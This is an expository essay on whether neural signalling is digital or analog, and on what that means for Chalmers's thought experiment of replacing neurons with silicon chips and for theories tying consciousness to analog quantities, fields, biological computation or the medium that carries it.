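The third step needs some defence, because anyone can write a spike train as a string of ones and zeros by cutting time into slots. Suppose we cut a tenth of a second into twenty slots of 5 ms and find spikes in five of them. There are 15,504 possible strings with five ones, each a different binary number. But a cell that responded only to the firing rate would respond to all of them in the same way, so the order of the digits would make no difference to it.

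If exact timing matters, the string records spike times too coarsely. A spike at 10.1 ms and one at 14.9 ms fall in the same slot, although a leaky neuron might fire in one case and not in the other. Narrower slots would reduce this error. Whether any slot is narrow enough to lose nothing depends on how much spike timing varies by chance. The theoretical neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith concludes from such noise that the brain is discrete. Even if he is right, a neuron, unlike a digital computer, has no clock to mark where one slot ends and the next begins.

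The fourth step is more open to question. A spike train consists of separate events, but the firing rate, which Piccinini regards as the typical neural signal, is graded. Similarly, an hourglass measures time by the amount of sand that has fallen, and few people would say that the separate grains prevent it from being an analog device.

### Maley's case for calling it analog

Maley (2017) uses the hourglass as one of his examples in *Toward Analog Neural Computation*. His objection to the digital reading starts from the time between spikes, which matters in at least two ways. Some neurons use precise timing, as in the auditory system, which can locate a sound from small differences in the timing of signals from its different parts. In other neurons the firing rate matters, and it may correspond to the strain on a muscle or the angle of a joint.

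Maley illustrates both with the Clapper, a gadget that switches a lamp on or off when someone claps. If it checked for claps only once every five seconds, the lamp would respond late, and several claps within the same five seconds would count as one. A digital circuit treats its signals this way, since its clock sets the window in which a voltage counts as a 0 or a 1. A gadget that made the lamp brighter the faster someone clapped would be closer to a neuron that uses its firing rate.

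Some researchers conclude from facts like these that the brain isn't a computer, and describe it instead as a dynamical system, whose state changes over time according to equations. Maley would rather widen the notion of computation to include manipulating analog representations. Firing rates fit his definition of analog representations, and so do spike times when a change in timing changes what the spikes represent.

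An old mechanical device, a gear between two toothed racks, illustrates Maley's view. If one rack moves forward, the gear travels half as far, and if both move, it travels half the sum of the two distances. The device adds two numbers without numerals, even if the racks can move only in discrete steps. A neuron's summation looks much more like this than like adding columns of figures, because the rise in voltage is itself the total. Maley assumes that the signals he discusses represent something, as his definition requires, though he grants that some neurons fire at random and that such firing represents nothing.

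Maley objects that Piccinini and Bahar's third kind of computation is ad hoc, because their broader definition adds only the brain to the list of computers. Analog computation has an independent history. It was the dominant technology until digital machines displaced it, and not all of its engineers thought it had to be continuous. Von Neumann's definition in a 1948 lecture supports Maley. He defined analog machines as those that represent numbers by physical quantities, such as the size of a current or the angle of a disk.

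A separate name for a category with one member may still be useful if neurons process signals in a way that no machine does. Piccinini says he agrees with Maley's main conclusion, given Maley's definition of analog computation, but unlike Maley, he denies that computation requires representation. They disagree little about the physiology of rates and timing, and differ mostly over which of two definitions of "analog" to use.

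### What the voltage before a spike can do

Both men's arguments about rates and timing would work even if every spike from a given cell were identical, but some experiments suggest that spikes differ in their effects. On the textbook picture, a sending neuron's voltage does not affect the next cell until it crosses the threshold, and then the effect is the same every time. Maley reviews evidence against this from several parts of the vertebrate brain. Alle and Geiger (2006) reported that mossy fibres, which are axons in the hippocampus, combine analog signals with spikes. Kole, Letzkus and Stuart (2007) found effects of spike shape in the cortex, as did Christie, Chiu and Jahr (2010) in the cerebellum.

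The most detailed results Maley describes come from Bialowas and colleagues (2015), who studied connections in CA3, a region of the hippocampus. They found that the closer a neuron's voltage was to the threshold before it fired, the more its spike affected the receiving cell. A spike that starts from a higher voltage rises less, so in these neurons a smaller rise went with a larger effect.

Part of the difference comes from how often transmission fails. A spike sometimes reaches the end of an axon without releasing any transmitter, and Bialowas and colleagues found that this happened less often when the voltage before the spike was higher. When two spikes were paired, the second tended to have the larger effect after a low starting voltage, and the first after a high one.

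Other work links the voltage of the cell body to the duration of the spike. A longer spike has a larger effect on the next cell. Potassium channels are one likely cause, because potassium flowing out of the axon helps to end a spike. Kole and colleagues concluded that Kv1 potassium channels at the base of the axon control the spike's form, and Bialowas and colleagues found that the related Kv1.1 channels determined the effect in CA3. Christie and colleagues found that a rise in the cell body's voltage too small to cause a spike could still increase release, through a process that depends on calcium.

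Maley gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so his review doesn't show how much they matter in a working brain. Even a small effect could matter if many cells shared it. Suppose 80 neurons fire at once onto a cell that needs 40 successful inputs to reach its threshold, as in the worked example with inputs of 0.5 mV and a gap of 20 mV. If each input fails independently half the time, the cell reaches its threshold about 54 percent of the time. If a higher voltage in the sending neurons reduces the failure rate to 45 percent, the figure rises to about 84 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a graded voltage in one set of cells could change whether another cell fires without adding any spikes to the input.

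Maley notes that failure rates affect how efficiently connections change, and in a model of CA3 by Sullivan and Levy (2003), failures made the network better at learning sequences. A replacement that never failed might therefore learn worse than the neuron it replaced.

How far along the axon the cell body's voltage can reach is just as important. Physiologists had long assumed that most synapses in the brain were too far away for it to matter, because graded potentials fade with distance. In the simplest model, a steady voltage in a long, uniform fibre falls off exponentially:

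V(x) = V₀ e^(−x/λ)

Here V₀ is the voltage change at the starting point, x is the distance from it, and λ is the length constant, the distance over which the change falls to about 37 percent. A rise of 10 mV would shrink to 3.7 mV after one length constant, 1.4 mV after two and 0.5 mV after three. Brief changes fade faster than steady ones. The cell body's voltage should therefore influence release most at nearby synapses, while distant ones receive little more than the spike. One neuron could then send a graded signal to nearby cells and a signal closer to all-or-none to cells further away.

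Some neurons send graded signals without spikes. According to a research summary quoted in Piccinini's post *Is the Brain Digital or Analog?*, neurons in some sensory organs and invertebrates vary their transmitter release directly with their voltage. Piccinini's fourth step doesn't apply to these cells, because they have no spikes to make their signals discrete. They are closer to analog devices by both his definition and Maley's. His argument is about typical neural signals, so these cells limit its scope but don't refute it.

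### Both digital and analog?

In the same post, Piccinini accepts that a study in *Nature* straightforwardly challenges the classic view of all-or-none signalling. But he resists the conclusion that a neuron with graded release is a hybrid, digital because it spikes and analog because its voltage modifies the effect of each spike. He thinks that computer scientists and engineers use "digital" and "analog" in fairly exact senses, while people who argue about brains use vaguer ones. The brain might be both in some loose sense, but we would learn little from this about whether it resembles either kind of computer.

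Eric Thomson, a neuroscientist who had worked with Piccinini on neural representation, replied that engineers also use "digital" and "analog" to describe signals. If all that matters is whether a spike occurred, the signal takes one of two values and is discrete. If the cell's voltage also matters, describing the signal requires a value from a continuous range as well. He thought this was a perfectly good way to distinguish digital from analog.

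Thomson is right about signals, but his point doesn't undermine Piccinini's. A digital computer must take strings of digits and produce others by rules that depend on which digits occur and in what order. Having two states isn't enough, since a doorbell button has two states. A neuron is even harder to describe as a digital computer if its spikes vary in their effect than if they are all the same. Piccinini and Maley both reject the digital reading, and the results on graded release strengthen the case against it, but these results don't establish whether the computation is analog or of a third kind.

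### What follows for a replacement

If Piccinini or Maley is right, a chip that calculates with binary numerals does not compute as a neuron does, but it could still have the same effects. Digital computers took over the work of analog machines without copying their methods. That work was mostly solving equations, however, and a neuron's replacement has to do more than calculate.

Piccinini's account leaves room for such a chip. He holds that cognitive states are multiply realizable, meaning that different mechanisms can produce the same state. In his view, the rules of neural computation depend on features such as the frequency and timing of signals, which can also occur in different materials. A silicon part that received spikes and sent out spikes at the right times would seem to follow the same rule as the neuron, whatever went on inside it. In his lecture, von Neumann similarly treated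 neurons as "black boxes", known only by their responses to given stimuli, so that he could study what larger systems they could form. But he warned that this method can't establish whether the assumed responses are correct, which physiologists have to find out by studying real cells.

Graded release shows why the warning matters. A designer who assumed spikes were all-or-none would build a chip that released the same average amount of transmitter each time it fired. Where the cell's earlier voltage affects release, that chip could match every spike of the original and still have the wrong effect on neighbouring neurons. A better chip would track the voltage the neuron would have had and adjust the release to match. It could store that voltage as a binary number, so graded release makes a neuron harder to replace but doesn't rule out digital hardware.

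The same problem arises when the surgeons in Chalmers's story replace a second neuron and join the two chips by a digital connection. A signal that indicates only a spike would leave out whatever the earlier voltage contributed. The first chip would also have to send a number for the voltage, or for the amount of transmitter the original neuron would have released.

That step also changes the kind of computation involved. While a chip exchanges real spikes and transmitter with living cells, it interacts with them as a neuron does, even if it works digitally inside. Once all the chips communicate in numerals, the whole system is a digital computer. Chalmers thinks this makes no difference to experience as long as the functional organization stays the same, whereas Arvan and Maley argue that it could be decisive.

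## The view that consciousness depends on continuous or analog physical quantities

If chips that exchanged only numerals replaced a whole brain, no physical quantity would have to grow when a sound got louder or a pain got worse. Three pairs of writers think something like this could matter to consciousness, for different reasons. Arvan and Maley think experience may be built from physical magnitudes that a digital machine would scramble. Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Alfredo Parra think that physical fields unify experience, and that no network of separate parts could do what the fields do as quickly. Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru think the brain's computation can't be separated from the physical processes that carry it out.

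### Experience as a combination of magnitudes

Arvan and Maley rely on four premises:

1. Neurons represent many things in an analog way, as when cells in the inner ear fire faster for a louder sound.
2. Experience is graded too, and its grades follow the stimulus. A lamp looks brighter as someone turns up a dimmer switch.
3. The experience of a whole mind consists of tiny experiences, or precursors of experience, that belong to fundamental physical quantities such as mass and charge. This is constitutive micropsychism, the most common form of panpsychism.
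4. A digital machine represents a quantity by a pattern of elements, each at one of a few fixed levels, so no physical amount in it has to rise and fall with the quantity.

From these premises, Arvan and Maley conclude that a brain combines physical magnitudes into orderly experience and a digital machine doesn't. They don't claim to know how the brain does this, and they leave open the combination problem, a well-known puzzle for panpsychists about how small experiences could add up to a large one.

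The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Its proponents accept that functionalists have no clear reason to think digital machines are at a disadvantage, since a digital machine could in principle simulate whatever the brain does, down to its particles. The same is true of people who, like Searle, identify consciousness with a large-scale feature of the brain. A computer screen can show a clock with turning hands even though the underlying process is digital, and a digital brain might have large-scale conscious states in a similar way. The argument works only if experience starts at the lowest physical level, in the quantities that digital engineers are free to choose.

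### Eight lit segments and the numeral 1000

Arvan and Maley count a bar-graph fuel gauge as analog, even though each of its segments is either on or off, like a bit in a binary number. To see why this could matter to experience, suppose each lit element contributes one small unit of experience and each unlit element none. A bar showing 7 contributes seven units, and a bar showing 8 contributes eight. In binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so the number of lit elements falls from three to one as the quantity rises. It reaches four at 15 (1111) and falls to one again at 16 (10000).

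The argument counts against only one of the three chips that stored a neuron's voltage in different ways, the one that used a binary number. It does not depend on smoothness.

Arvan and Maley argue that even if a digital machine used ten voltages instead of two, its total voltage would not rise and fall with the number it represents. Such a decimal machine might represent 828 by elements at eight, two and eight volts. The first eight stands for eight hundred and the last for eight, but both elements have the same voltage, so they add the same amount to the total.

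Longer strings don't help either, in their view. Suppose that five volts feels red, zero volts feels green, and a machine codes a shade of blue as 10101011111. If eleven elements hold the string at once, the machine experiences eight patches of red and three of green rather than blue. If a single element runs through the string one digit at a time, the machine still doesn't experience blue, only flashes of red and green.

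They also ask why the robot in the *Terminator* films, whose view of the world appears on screen as a picture in a few shades, couldn't see what the audience sees. They answer that if each pixel takes one of four levels, a digital system works equally well with any four voltages in any order. As a light gets brighter, one robot's voltages might go from 4 to −3 to 1 to 200, while another robot that behaves identically uses different ones. A designer could even code one pixel by voltage, the next by temperature and a third by the position of a gear. Real computers already mix media, using voltages in cache memory, magnetic fields on hard drives and pits on discs. On this view, a digital machine could have coherent experience only if its voltages happened to line up with the right feelings.

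An engineer could design each pixel so that its voltage rises with brightness. That pixel would be analog by Maley's definition, even with only four levels. So the argument applies to a way of coding quantities and does not rule out silicon itself. Arvan and Maley leave open whether analog silicon could support coherent experience, because nobody knows which physical quantities would have to be involved.

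### Doubts about the panpsychist argument

Some critics point out that computers code colours in 24 bits, eight for each of three dimensions, which allows about 16.8 million colours. This shows that a digital code can carry enough information about a shade. Arvan and Maley accept that, but reply that a string of bits can carry this information without feeling like the shade. A screen also turns the code back into amounts of light before anyone sees it.

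A more serious objection is that the argument depends on special laws of nature that link particular physical amounts to particular feelings. Nobody has found such laws, and without them, two machines that work the same way, part for part, could not differ in their experiences. Arvan and Maley can reply that they defend only a conditional claim, and that the panpsychist premise already implies some connection of this kind. But then the argument gives readers who reject the premise no reason to worry about digital machines.

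The laws would also have to treat spikes differently from bits. A louder sound can make a cell fire 100 times a second instead of 50 without any single pulse getting bigger. Whatever combines the tiny experiences must therefore add up many nearly identical pulses over time, counting them equally rather than weighting them by place as a binary numeral does. That may be how nature works, but without a solution to the combination problem we have no particular reason to expect it. Arvan and Maley also mention graded features of single spikes and of the fields around cells, which might avoid the difficulty.

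Other critics distrust the intuition behind the argument. People tend to imagine analog things as smooth and subtle and digital things as harsh, so consciousness seems to belong with analog things. But a film looks continuous even though it consists of separate frames. The Lewis-Maley definition answers part of this objection because it doesn't require smoothness. The second premise still depends on introspection, which Arvan and Maley admit can be unreliable. They defend using introspection by arguing that philosophers of consciousness do so routinely, that there is no good alternative, and that few things are as certain as the fact that red comes in shades.

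A digital machine might also report that red shades gradually into orange, even if its experience were mere static. It would then be much more mistaken than Joe, the patient in Chalmers's thought experiment who describes bright red while seeing a tepid pink. So our own reports of gradual shading are no evidence that our brains are analog. Defenders of the analog view would have to hold that we know our own experience in some way that doesn't show up in what we say.

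*Non-analogical panpsychism*, a preprint, challenges the argument from within panpsychism. It identifies the analog distinction and the definition of coherent consciousness as points the reasoning depends on.

Arvan and Maley grant that a digital circuit could be equivalent to a neuron and deny only that this suffices for consciousness. They say that converting a machine from digital to analog might give it coherent experience without any detectable change in its behaviour. In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) object to the view that only biological systems are conscious even if machines can process information in the same way, and their objection also applies to Arvan and Maley's claim. Every experimental test of consciousness ultimately relies on what people say or do, so none could show that a chip had removed a patient's experience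 if the patient's reports stayed the same. Klatzmann and Doerig grant that the experience might still have disappeared. A panpsychist can accept all this and reply that the case for panpsychism was always philosophical.

### Fields and the speed of computation

Parra (2025), in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, makes the bolder claim that no artificial neuron could be equivalent. His post draws on a video by Gómez-Emilsson, a consciousness researcher. Parra first points out that the textbook model of a neuron, which adds up inputs and compares the total with a threshold, omits the computation in dendrites, much of the chemistry inside the cell, and the electric field that neurons generate together, which can affect their firing. He thinks anyone who wants to ignore these things has to show that they don't matter.

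Parra thinks that even a model that included them all would fail, because it would be too slow. Changes in an electromagnetic field spread at the speed of light, and he believes this lets the brain process some information almost instantly. A machine that had to calculate the same effects would fall behind. He compares such a machine to a self-driving car that recognizes pedestrians correctly but takes seconds instead of milliseconds.

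One reply is that a simulation could run as slowly as necessary if everything in it slowed equally, because only the relative timing of events inside it would matter. Parra answers that even some simple systems, simulated in enough detail, would take longer than the age of the universe. He also doubts that we can save time by leaving detail out. A good fluid simulation ignores individual atoms, but it won't predict what happens if the fluid becomes extremely hot or someone fires a beam of electrons through it. He says you need an actual laser beam to reproduce everything a laser beam does.

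Parra also argues from the unity of experience: a person's sights, sounds and thoughts at any given moment seem to belong to one experience. He thinks that when we treat the separate parts of a computer as one system, the unity is only our interpretation and has no effects of its own. He therefore favours the idea that the fundamental fields of physics are fields of experience. Some reply that reality may be binary at the deepest level, in which case bits have already produced minds. Following Gómez-Emilsson, Parra says that they are assuming what they have to prove. Physicists haven't established that reality is binary, and string theory, for one, suggests something quite different.

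A chip doesn't have to keep pace with an electric field, as long as it works out the field's effect before the neuron would have responded. This weakens the speed argument, because light crosses 15 cm, roughly the length of a brain, in about half a nanosecond, while a spike lasts one or two milliseconds, millions of times longer. A single chip among living cells could measure the field around it. A whole brain of chips would have to calculate the field or generate a real one. Calculating it would be a very large job, but the amount of computation would grow no faster than the number of pairs of cells.

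The age of the universe becomes relevant if neurons depend on quantum entanglement, in which particles share a joint state that we can't describe one particle at a time. A general description of n entangled two-state particles takes about 2^n numbers, which for 300 particles is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Parra points out that xenon isotopes whose nuclei have spin, a quantum property, are much weaker anaesthetics than isotopes whose nuclei don't. This suggests that nuclear spin can affect anaesthesia, but it doesn't show that neurons rely on entanglement among large numbers of particles. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) also point out in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that quantum theories of consciousness don't rule out a conscious machine that runs on quantum hardware.

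### Porter's and Shiller's replies

Mitchell Porter, who replied to the post, shares much of Parra's outlook. He once worked for Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist who defends a quantum theory of consciousness, and one of his first ideas was that knots of electromagnetic or gravitational flux might underlie the mind. But he doesn't think the complexity of neurons counts against the computational view. If other processes in the cell matter, a replacement may have to include them too, which only means the simulation needs more detail than people used to think.

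Parra answered Porter that if consciousness is a particular substrate, an emulation that leaves out the finer levels is by definition not that substrate and so can't be conscious. His post made a different argument, that no artificial neuron could match a real one. Evidence about speed is relevant only to the argument in the post, because his answer to Porter would apply even to a chip that matched perfectly.

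Some field theories make only the second denial. Chandaria and colleagues discuss Johnjoe McFadden's theory that the brain's electromagnetic field combines information from many neurons and influences their firing in return. A machine might integrate information equally well by other means, but on this theory it would lack the mechanism needed for consciousness. Ordinary computers would not qualify, because engineers design them to suppress stray fields between their parts, but hardware designed to produce and use rich fields might.

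Porter raised two other difficulties. Entanglement may provide too much unity, because a theory has to tie the parts of one mind together while keeping them separate from other minds. Parra hopes that entanglement will provide just the right amount. Porter also thinks that evidence for quantum biology in conscious thought is still lacking. Both men suspect that computational states are too vague to be conscious states, since a computer's physics doesn't fix exactly where one computational state ends and the next begins. Porter concedes that states of mind might be vague as well.

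The philosopher Derek Shiller asked how facts about quantum physics could influence what we believe about consciousness. Beliefs are large-scale states of the brain. If consciousness consists of quantum effects and our beliefs about it respond to the facts, those effects must change the brain in very specific ways. Shiller sees no obvious mechanism for this. Without one, we would hold the same beliefs about our experience whether or not they were true. Parra replied that he expects the mechanism not to be obvious.

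Shiller's question is easier to answer for electric fields, because they can affect firing. But if a field influences what we say about our experience by changing when neurons fire, a chip could in principle measure or calculate that influence and respond to it. If the field has no such influence, it can't help explain why we say we are conscious.

### Biological computationalism

Milinkovic and Aru set out their view in *On biological and artificial consciousness*, and summarized it for the public in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026). They accept that brains compute, but think researchers have relied too much on the model of software running on hardware. They think consciousness may depend on the kind of computation brains do, which they say has three features.

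The first is that it is hybrid. Spikes and transmitter release are discrete events, but they take place among continuously changing voltages and chemical concentrations. These affect when the events occur, and the events change them in turn. Piccinini also refuses to call the brain either digital or analog, but his reason is that neural signals fit neither type, whereas Milinkovic and Aru think both kinds of process are present and constantly affect each other.

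Secondly, the computation is "scale-inseparable", meaning it has no clean division into levels. A program gives the same results on different chips, so a programmer can ignore the transistors. The brain has no comparable boundary between an algorithm and the material that runs it. If extra open channels make a neuron's membrane leakier and cut its time constant from 20 ms to 10 ms, the second group in the earlier example of a split volley would need 33 inputs to trigger a spike instead of 28. The change in the material has changed the rule by which the neuron adds, and in this sense, Milinkovic and Aru say, the algorithm is the substrate.

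The third feature is that the brain has to run on little power, which shapes how it learns and what it can represent. Milinkovic and Aru think the close coupling between levels is a way of saving energy.

They say they are not arguing for "biology or nothing", and that a new substrate might work if it had the same three features. This allows hybrid hardware, but being analog would not be enough. A chip that stored its voltage as charge on a capacitor would have a continuous state, yet could still have neatly separated levels and a design that ignored energy. Milinkovic told The Brighter Side of News, in *Scientists rethink consciousness in the age of intelligent machines*, that synthetic consciousness, if possible at all, will require new forms of hardware.

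Whether this view denies that a digital chip could be equivalent to a neuron depends on the grain at which the two are compared. Milinkovic and Aru allow that digital systems may become increasingly capable, and they don't rule out a chip that reproduces a neuron's inputs and outputs. They deny that this would be enough for consciousness, because the chip would simulate the brain's computation without carrying it out. At a grain that includes the continuous processes, they would say the chip isn't equivalent. Chalmers thinks we can stop at any grain fine enough to determine behaviour, but Milinkovic and Aru think the brain's levels are too entangled for there to be such a natural stopping point.

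*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) describes a related argument that consciousness unfolds continuously in time, whereas a digital computer can pause without affecting its computation. The first chip in a living brain could not pause without missing its neighbours' spikes. A brain made entirely of chips could pause if the rest of its world paused too. Chalmers's patient would therefore not acquire this supposed defect until late in the series of operations.

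The main weakness of biological computationalism is the step from how brains compute to what consciousness needs. Milinkovic and Aru point to aspects of experience such as its unity and its sensitivity to context. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* objects that this doesn't fully establish that the three features of brain computation are part of what consciousness is, rather than accidents of how it evolved. *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) relays a neuroscientist's question about why these features would be essential to consciousness when they aren't essential to other things the body does, such as controlling movement. The third feature looks especially doubtful. *Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a blog post that accepts the first two, says an artificial system might face different physical limits, or practically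 none, and sees no reason that should matter.

The appeal to continuous processes needs a similar defence. One argument for their importance comes from continuous chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow until they change the outcome. A digital computer rounds its numbers, so it can't follow the exact path of such a system for long. Klatzmann and Doerig reply that chaotic systems stay within a limited range of patterns, which a digital model can reproduce even after it has lost the exact path. Weather models soon get the details of a particular day wrong, but they still capture how hurricanes form and how large they grow. If consciousness depends on the pattern, rounding may not matter, and anyone who thinks it depends on the exact path has to explain why.

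Klatzmann and Doerig think a theory like Milinkovic and Aru's can be scientific if it predicts when consciousness is present or absent. To show that only biology can support consciousness, someone would have to find a feature that machines can't have and show that consciousness depends on it. They find reasons to think that processing across many scales would be extremely hard to build into a machine, but no evidence that consciousness depends on the features that make it so hard.

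## The view that only something very like a neuron can do a neuron's work

Some philosophers think a silicon chip could not fully take over a neuron's role, even setting aside whether it could support consciousness. They agree with functionalists that what matters about a part of the brain is what it does, but they think these parts do so many things, and rely so heavily on their own chemistry, that very few other materials could do the same. If they are right, the surgeons in Chalmers's thought experiment could not replace even the first neuron.

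### How a function narrows the choice of materials

In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam called it "overwhelmingly probable" that some psychological states are multiply realizable across species, so that a person and an octopus, for instance, could both be in pain despite their different brains. Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, treats Putnam's claim as a bet about the facts, and thinks that forty years of neuroscience have made it a much worse one. Her reasoning goes roughly as follows:

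1. Functionalists identify a part of a mind by its causal role in the whole system.
2. A causal role limits what can fill it. A corkscrew can be steel or brass but not wax.
3. The more roles one part plays at once, the fewer materials can play them all.
4. Parts of the brain play many roles at once, because evolution tied the brain's signalling to the chemistry that keeps its cells alive.
5. The brain's functional organization therefore allows far fewer materials than Putnam supposed, and perhaps only materials much like its own.

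Cao illustrates the conclusion with a green brain. The brain's colour is not one of its functions, so a functionalist has no objection to a green one. But probably no set of green materials could do everything the brain's materials do, in which case the laws of nature rule out a green duplicate. They might also rule out a silicon one.

Her examples are things a neuron does besides adding up inputs and firing. Nitric oxide carries signals between cells by diffusing through their membranes, without a synapse. Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, help regulate synapses. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also acts as a signal, as does adenosine, which forms when ATP breaks down. A designer couldn't simply substitute a similar molecule such as guanosine for adenosine, because neurons have receptors for guanosine too, and its effects only partly overlap with adenosine's. Dopamine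 affects both cognitive control and blood flow.

Cao also questions what the unit of replacement should be. Some dendrites produce local spikes that release transmitter nearby and rarely affect the cell body, so the relevant unit may sometimes be a dendrite or a group of dendrites. She also counts a neuron's changes to itself among its outputs, because they alter how it will respond later. Over a few hundred milliseconds, a chip might not need to learn, but it might still need to adapt to repeated input as the neuron would.

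People sometimes argue that thinking must be multiply realizable because an answer is the same whether someone speaks it or a screen displays it. Cao replies that the two are the same only because we translate them. A chess program can announce a move by voice or by lighting up pixels, since the players can turn either into a move on the board. A neuron's neighbours can't translate like this because they respond to particular molecules at particular receptors, so a chip among living cells has to supply those molecules.

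Her argument concerns only functional organization, and she says it is compatible with Chalmers's principle that the same organization always brings the same experience. It also applies only to the full range of what a brain does in ordinary life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about copying a narrow ability in another material under restricted conditions, where far fewer properties matter.

### Functional sameness as a matter of degree

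Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, credits Cao with changing his mind about whether the hardware matters. He thinks philosophers have become used to talking about a perfect functional duplicate of a brain in some other material, and that the idea doesn't really make sense. In his view, two systems can be more or less alike in what they do. If a process takes a millisecond longer in one, or two parallel processes are slightly less synchronized, there is no further fact about whether the systems are "functionally the same".

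This affects the replacement story because small differences add up. Godfrey-Smith expects each new chip to change the system slightly, in its internal timing and then in its behaviour. Experience could change along with them, "first a little, then a lot". He makes the same objection to Chalmers's switch between a neural circuit and its silicon backup. Flipping the switch would make some difference that an observer could detect, whatever the person notices.

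Chalmers has answered that a chip's responses only have to fall within the range that noise already produces in the neuron. Godfrey-Smith replies that this compares single operations, whereas neurons constantly change as a result of their own activity, so differences compound over time. Such differences could easily arise, since a timing shift of a tenth of a millisecond can determine whether a cell fires, as in the split volley, and one extra spike can change the strength of a synapse.

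However, the original brain would also diverge from itself if it could live through the same day twice with different noise. Divergence therefore counts against the chips only if they push the brain in a direction that noise would not, as chips that never learned would do. Godfrey-Smith's point also doesn't fully answer the case of Joe, Chalmers's half-replaced patient. Joe would still be badly wrong about his own experience even if his words came out a few milliseconds late. Godfrey-Smith concedes that his objection doesn't show that biological details matter, but he thinks it removes the pressure to assume that they don't.

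His positive case rests on brain waves, the rhythmic electrical activity that electrodes on the scalp can pick up. These rhythms come largely from ion movements too weak to trigger spikes. An early experiment in fruit flies linked waves at 20 to 30 cycles a second to attention. These waves grew or shrank with reward and were much weaker in a sleep-like state. In a later experiment, flies saw a large and a small object that flickered at different rates. They normally attended to the large one, and their brain activity matched its flicker. When the experimenters activated a reward circuit to make the small object more attractive, the flies' own waves synchronized with the small object's flicker instead.

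Godfrey-Smith conjectures that experience depends on this combination of cell-to-cell signalling and diffuse waves. A wave that many senses and moods can disturb at once would also help explain why experience comes as a single whole, with some things in focus and others in the background. The fly experiments show that the waves track attention, but they would also do so if they were only a by-product of it. The philosopher Ned Block asked him why, if the waves matter so much, flicker from electric lights, which we are exposed to all day, has no obvious effects on experience. Godfrey-Smith called this a good question and left it open.

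If he is right about the waves, a chip that exchanged only spikes and transmitter would leave a gap in them, though a different kind of chip might not. He says an artificial system may not need to be alive, or made of the same materials as us, as long as it physically has large-scale activity like a brain's and doesn't merely model it.

### Why evolution would tie a function to its material

Cao and Godfrey-Smith describe how brains happen to work. Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, argues that evolution could hardly have made them work any other way. A computation is often said to be medium-independent, meaning that it can run in any material with enough distinguishable states. Chirimuuta thinks this tells us little about brains, since a computation that would need a data centre the size of Asia is not a realistic alternative to one.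 She therefore defines a more practical notion. What a system does is practically medium-independent if there is a formal description of it that meets two conditions:

1. People could feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material, with resources they can reasonably expect to have.
2. The description accounts for everything we have found that the system can do.

For the brain, Chirimuuta restricts this to cognitive abilities. Digital computers easily meet both conditions, because their designers made sure that almost nothing about the hardware affects the result. She thinks that descriptions of the brain fail one condition or the other. Artificial neural networks run on silicon but omit the brain's chemistry, and they learn at very different rates from animals. A description that included the chemistry might account for everything the brain does, but running it would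 take too much computation. She draws on Cao's point that each neuron has many chemical sensors, and says there seems to be no efficient way to reproduce them except by reproducing the original chemistry. So a circuit that matched a neuron in every respect would be close to a copy of one.

Chirimuuta's argument from evolution starts with energy. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest, so wasteful signalling would have been a serious disadvantage. Signalling uses the least energy when it exploits what the material already does. If you signal with your arm and only "up" and "down" count, the arm carries one bit. If the person watching can tell sixteen angles apart, it carries four bits, but the code now depends on how arms move and would be harder to transfer to, say, a lamp with an on-off switch. A system that can be transferred to a very different material has to leave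 most of its present material's properties unused. It may also have to use energy to keep those properties under control, as a computer does when it runs fans so that heat won't disturb its voltages. Chirimuuta concludes that the brain could not have evolved with such inefficient signalling, and that it is therefore practically medium-dependent.

A case from engineering supports her. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth (2025) describes how Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary search program to configure computer chips for various tasks. Some of the resulting designs relied on where the components lay relative to the power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried to remove this dependence by evolving chips in fridges set to different temperatures. Even in silicon, a search that rewards only results will use whatever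 physical quirks are available.

But the chips also show a gap in the argument. A circuit can depend on its material even if its task does not, since an engineer might do the same task with a conventional circuit that didn't depend on temperature. Whether the same is true of a neuron depends on what the rest of the brain needs from it. Cao would say that the rest of the brain evolved around the neuron's quirks and came to rely on many of them. She calls this "generative entrenchment", a term from the philosopher William Wimsatt.

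Evolution also sometimes favours signals that use more energy. Most signalling in the brain relies on local chemistry, which uses little energy, but neurons use spikes, which need more, when a signal has to travel far or arrive at a precise time. A spike discards much of the detail about the voltage that produced it. Brains also have to keep working as their molecules are replaced and some of their cells die, which favours functions that don't depend on every detail. Cao quotes an earlier paper in which Chirimuuta herself compared such functions to the spiral of a tornado, which persists while the air in it constantly changes.

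### Does the replacement argument assume what it needs?

Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He makes two objections to the replacement argument, and both can sound like accusations of circular reasoning.

The complaint about experience comes from Block, who argues that if consciousness depends on the brain's material, a patient's experience would change as the chips went in, so anyone who says it stays the same has assumed the answer. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical blog post, replies that the argument uses a thought experiment as philosophers normally do, describing a case and showing that views like Block's imply something about it that we don't find believable, rather than simply assuming the answer. The post adds that Block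 has since changed his mind about the charge.

Seth also points out that people can fail to notice large changes in what they see. The post answers that people in those experiments usually miss the changes because they are attending to something else, whereas Chalmers's patient is looking straight at the colour that changes. Joe's case compares different systems along the series, so it doesn't involve noticing a change. It seems unbelievable because of how wrong Joe is at a single moment.

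Seth's objection to the chip is more effective. In the story, a silicon cell matches a neuron's inputs and outputs in all situations, and Seth thinks there are good reasons to believe no such cell is possible. Besides the influences on Cao's list, he cites evidence that some spikes protect the neuron from a build-up of damaging metabolic by-products. A neuron's firing would then depend partly on its health. If the chips can't match the neurons, the patient's behaviour will change, and we no longer have a reason to think the experience must stay the same. Seth adds that we can't learn much about the actual world by "just imagining" that an impossible part exists.

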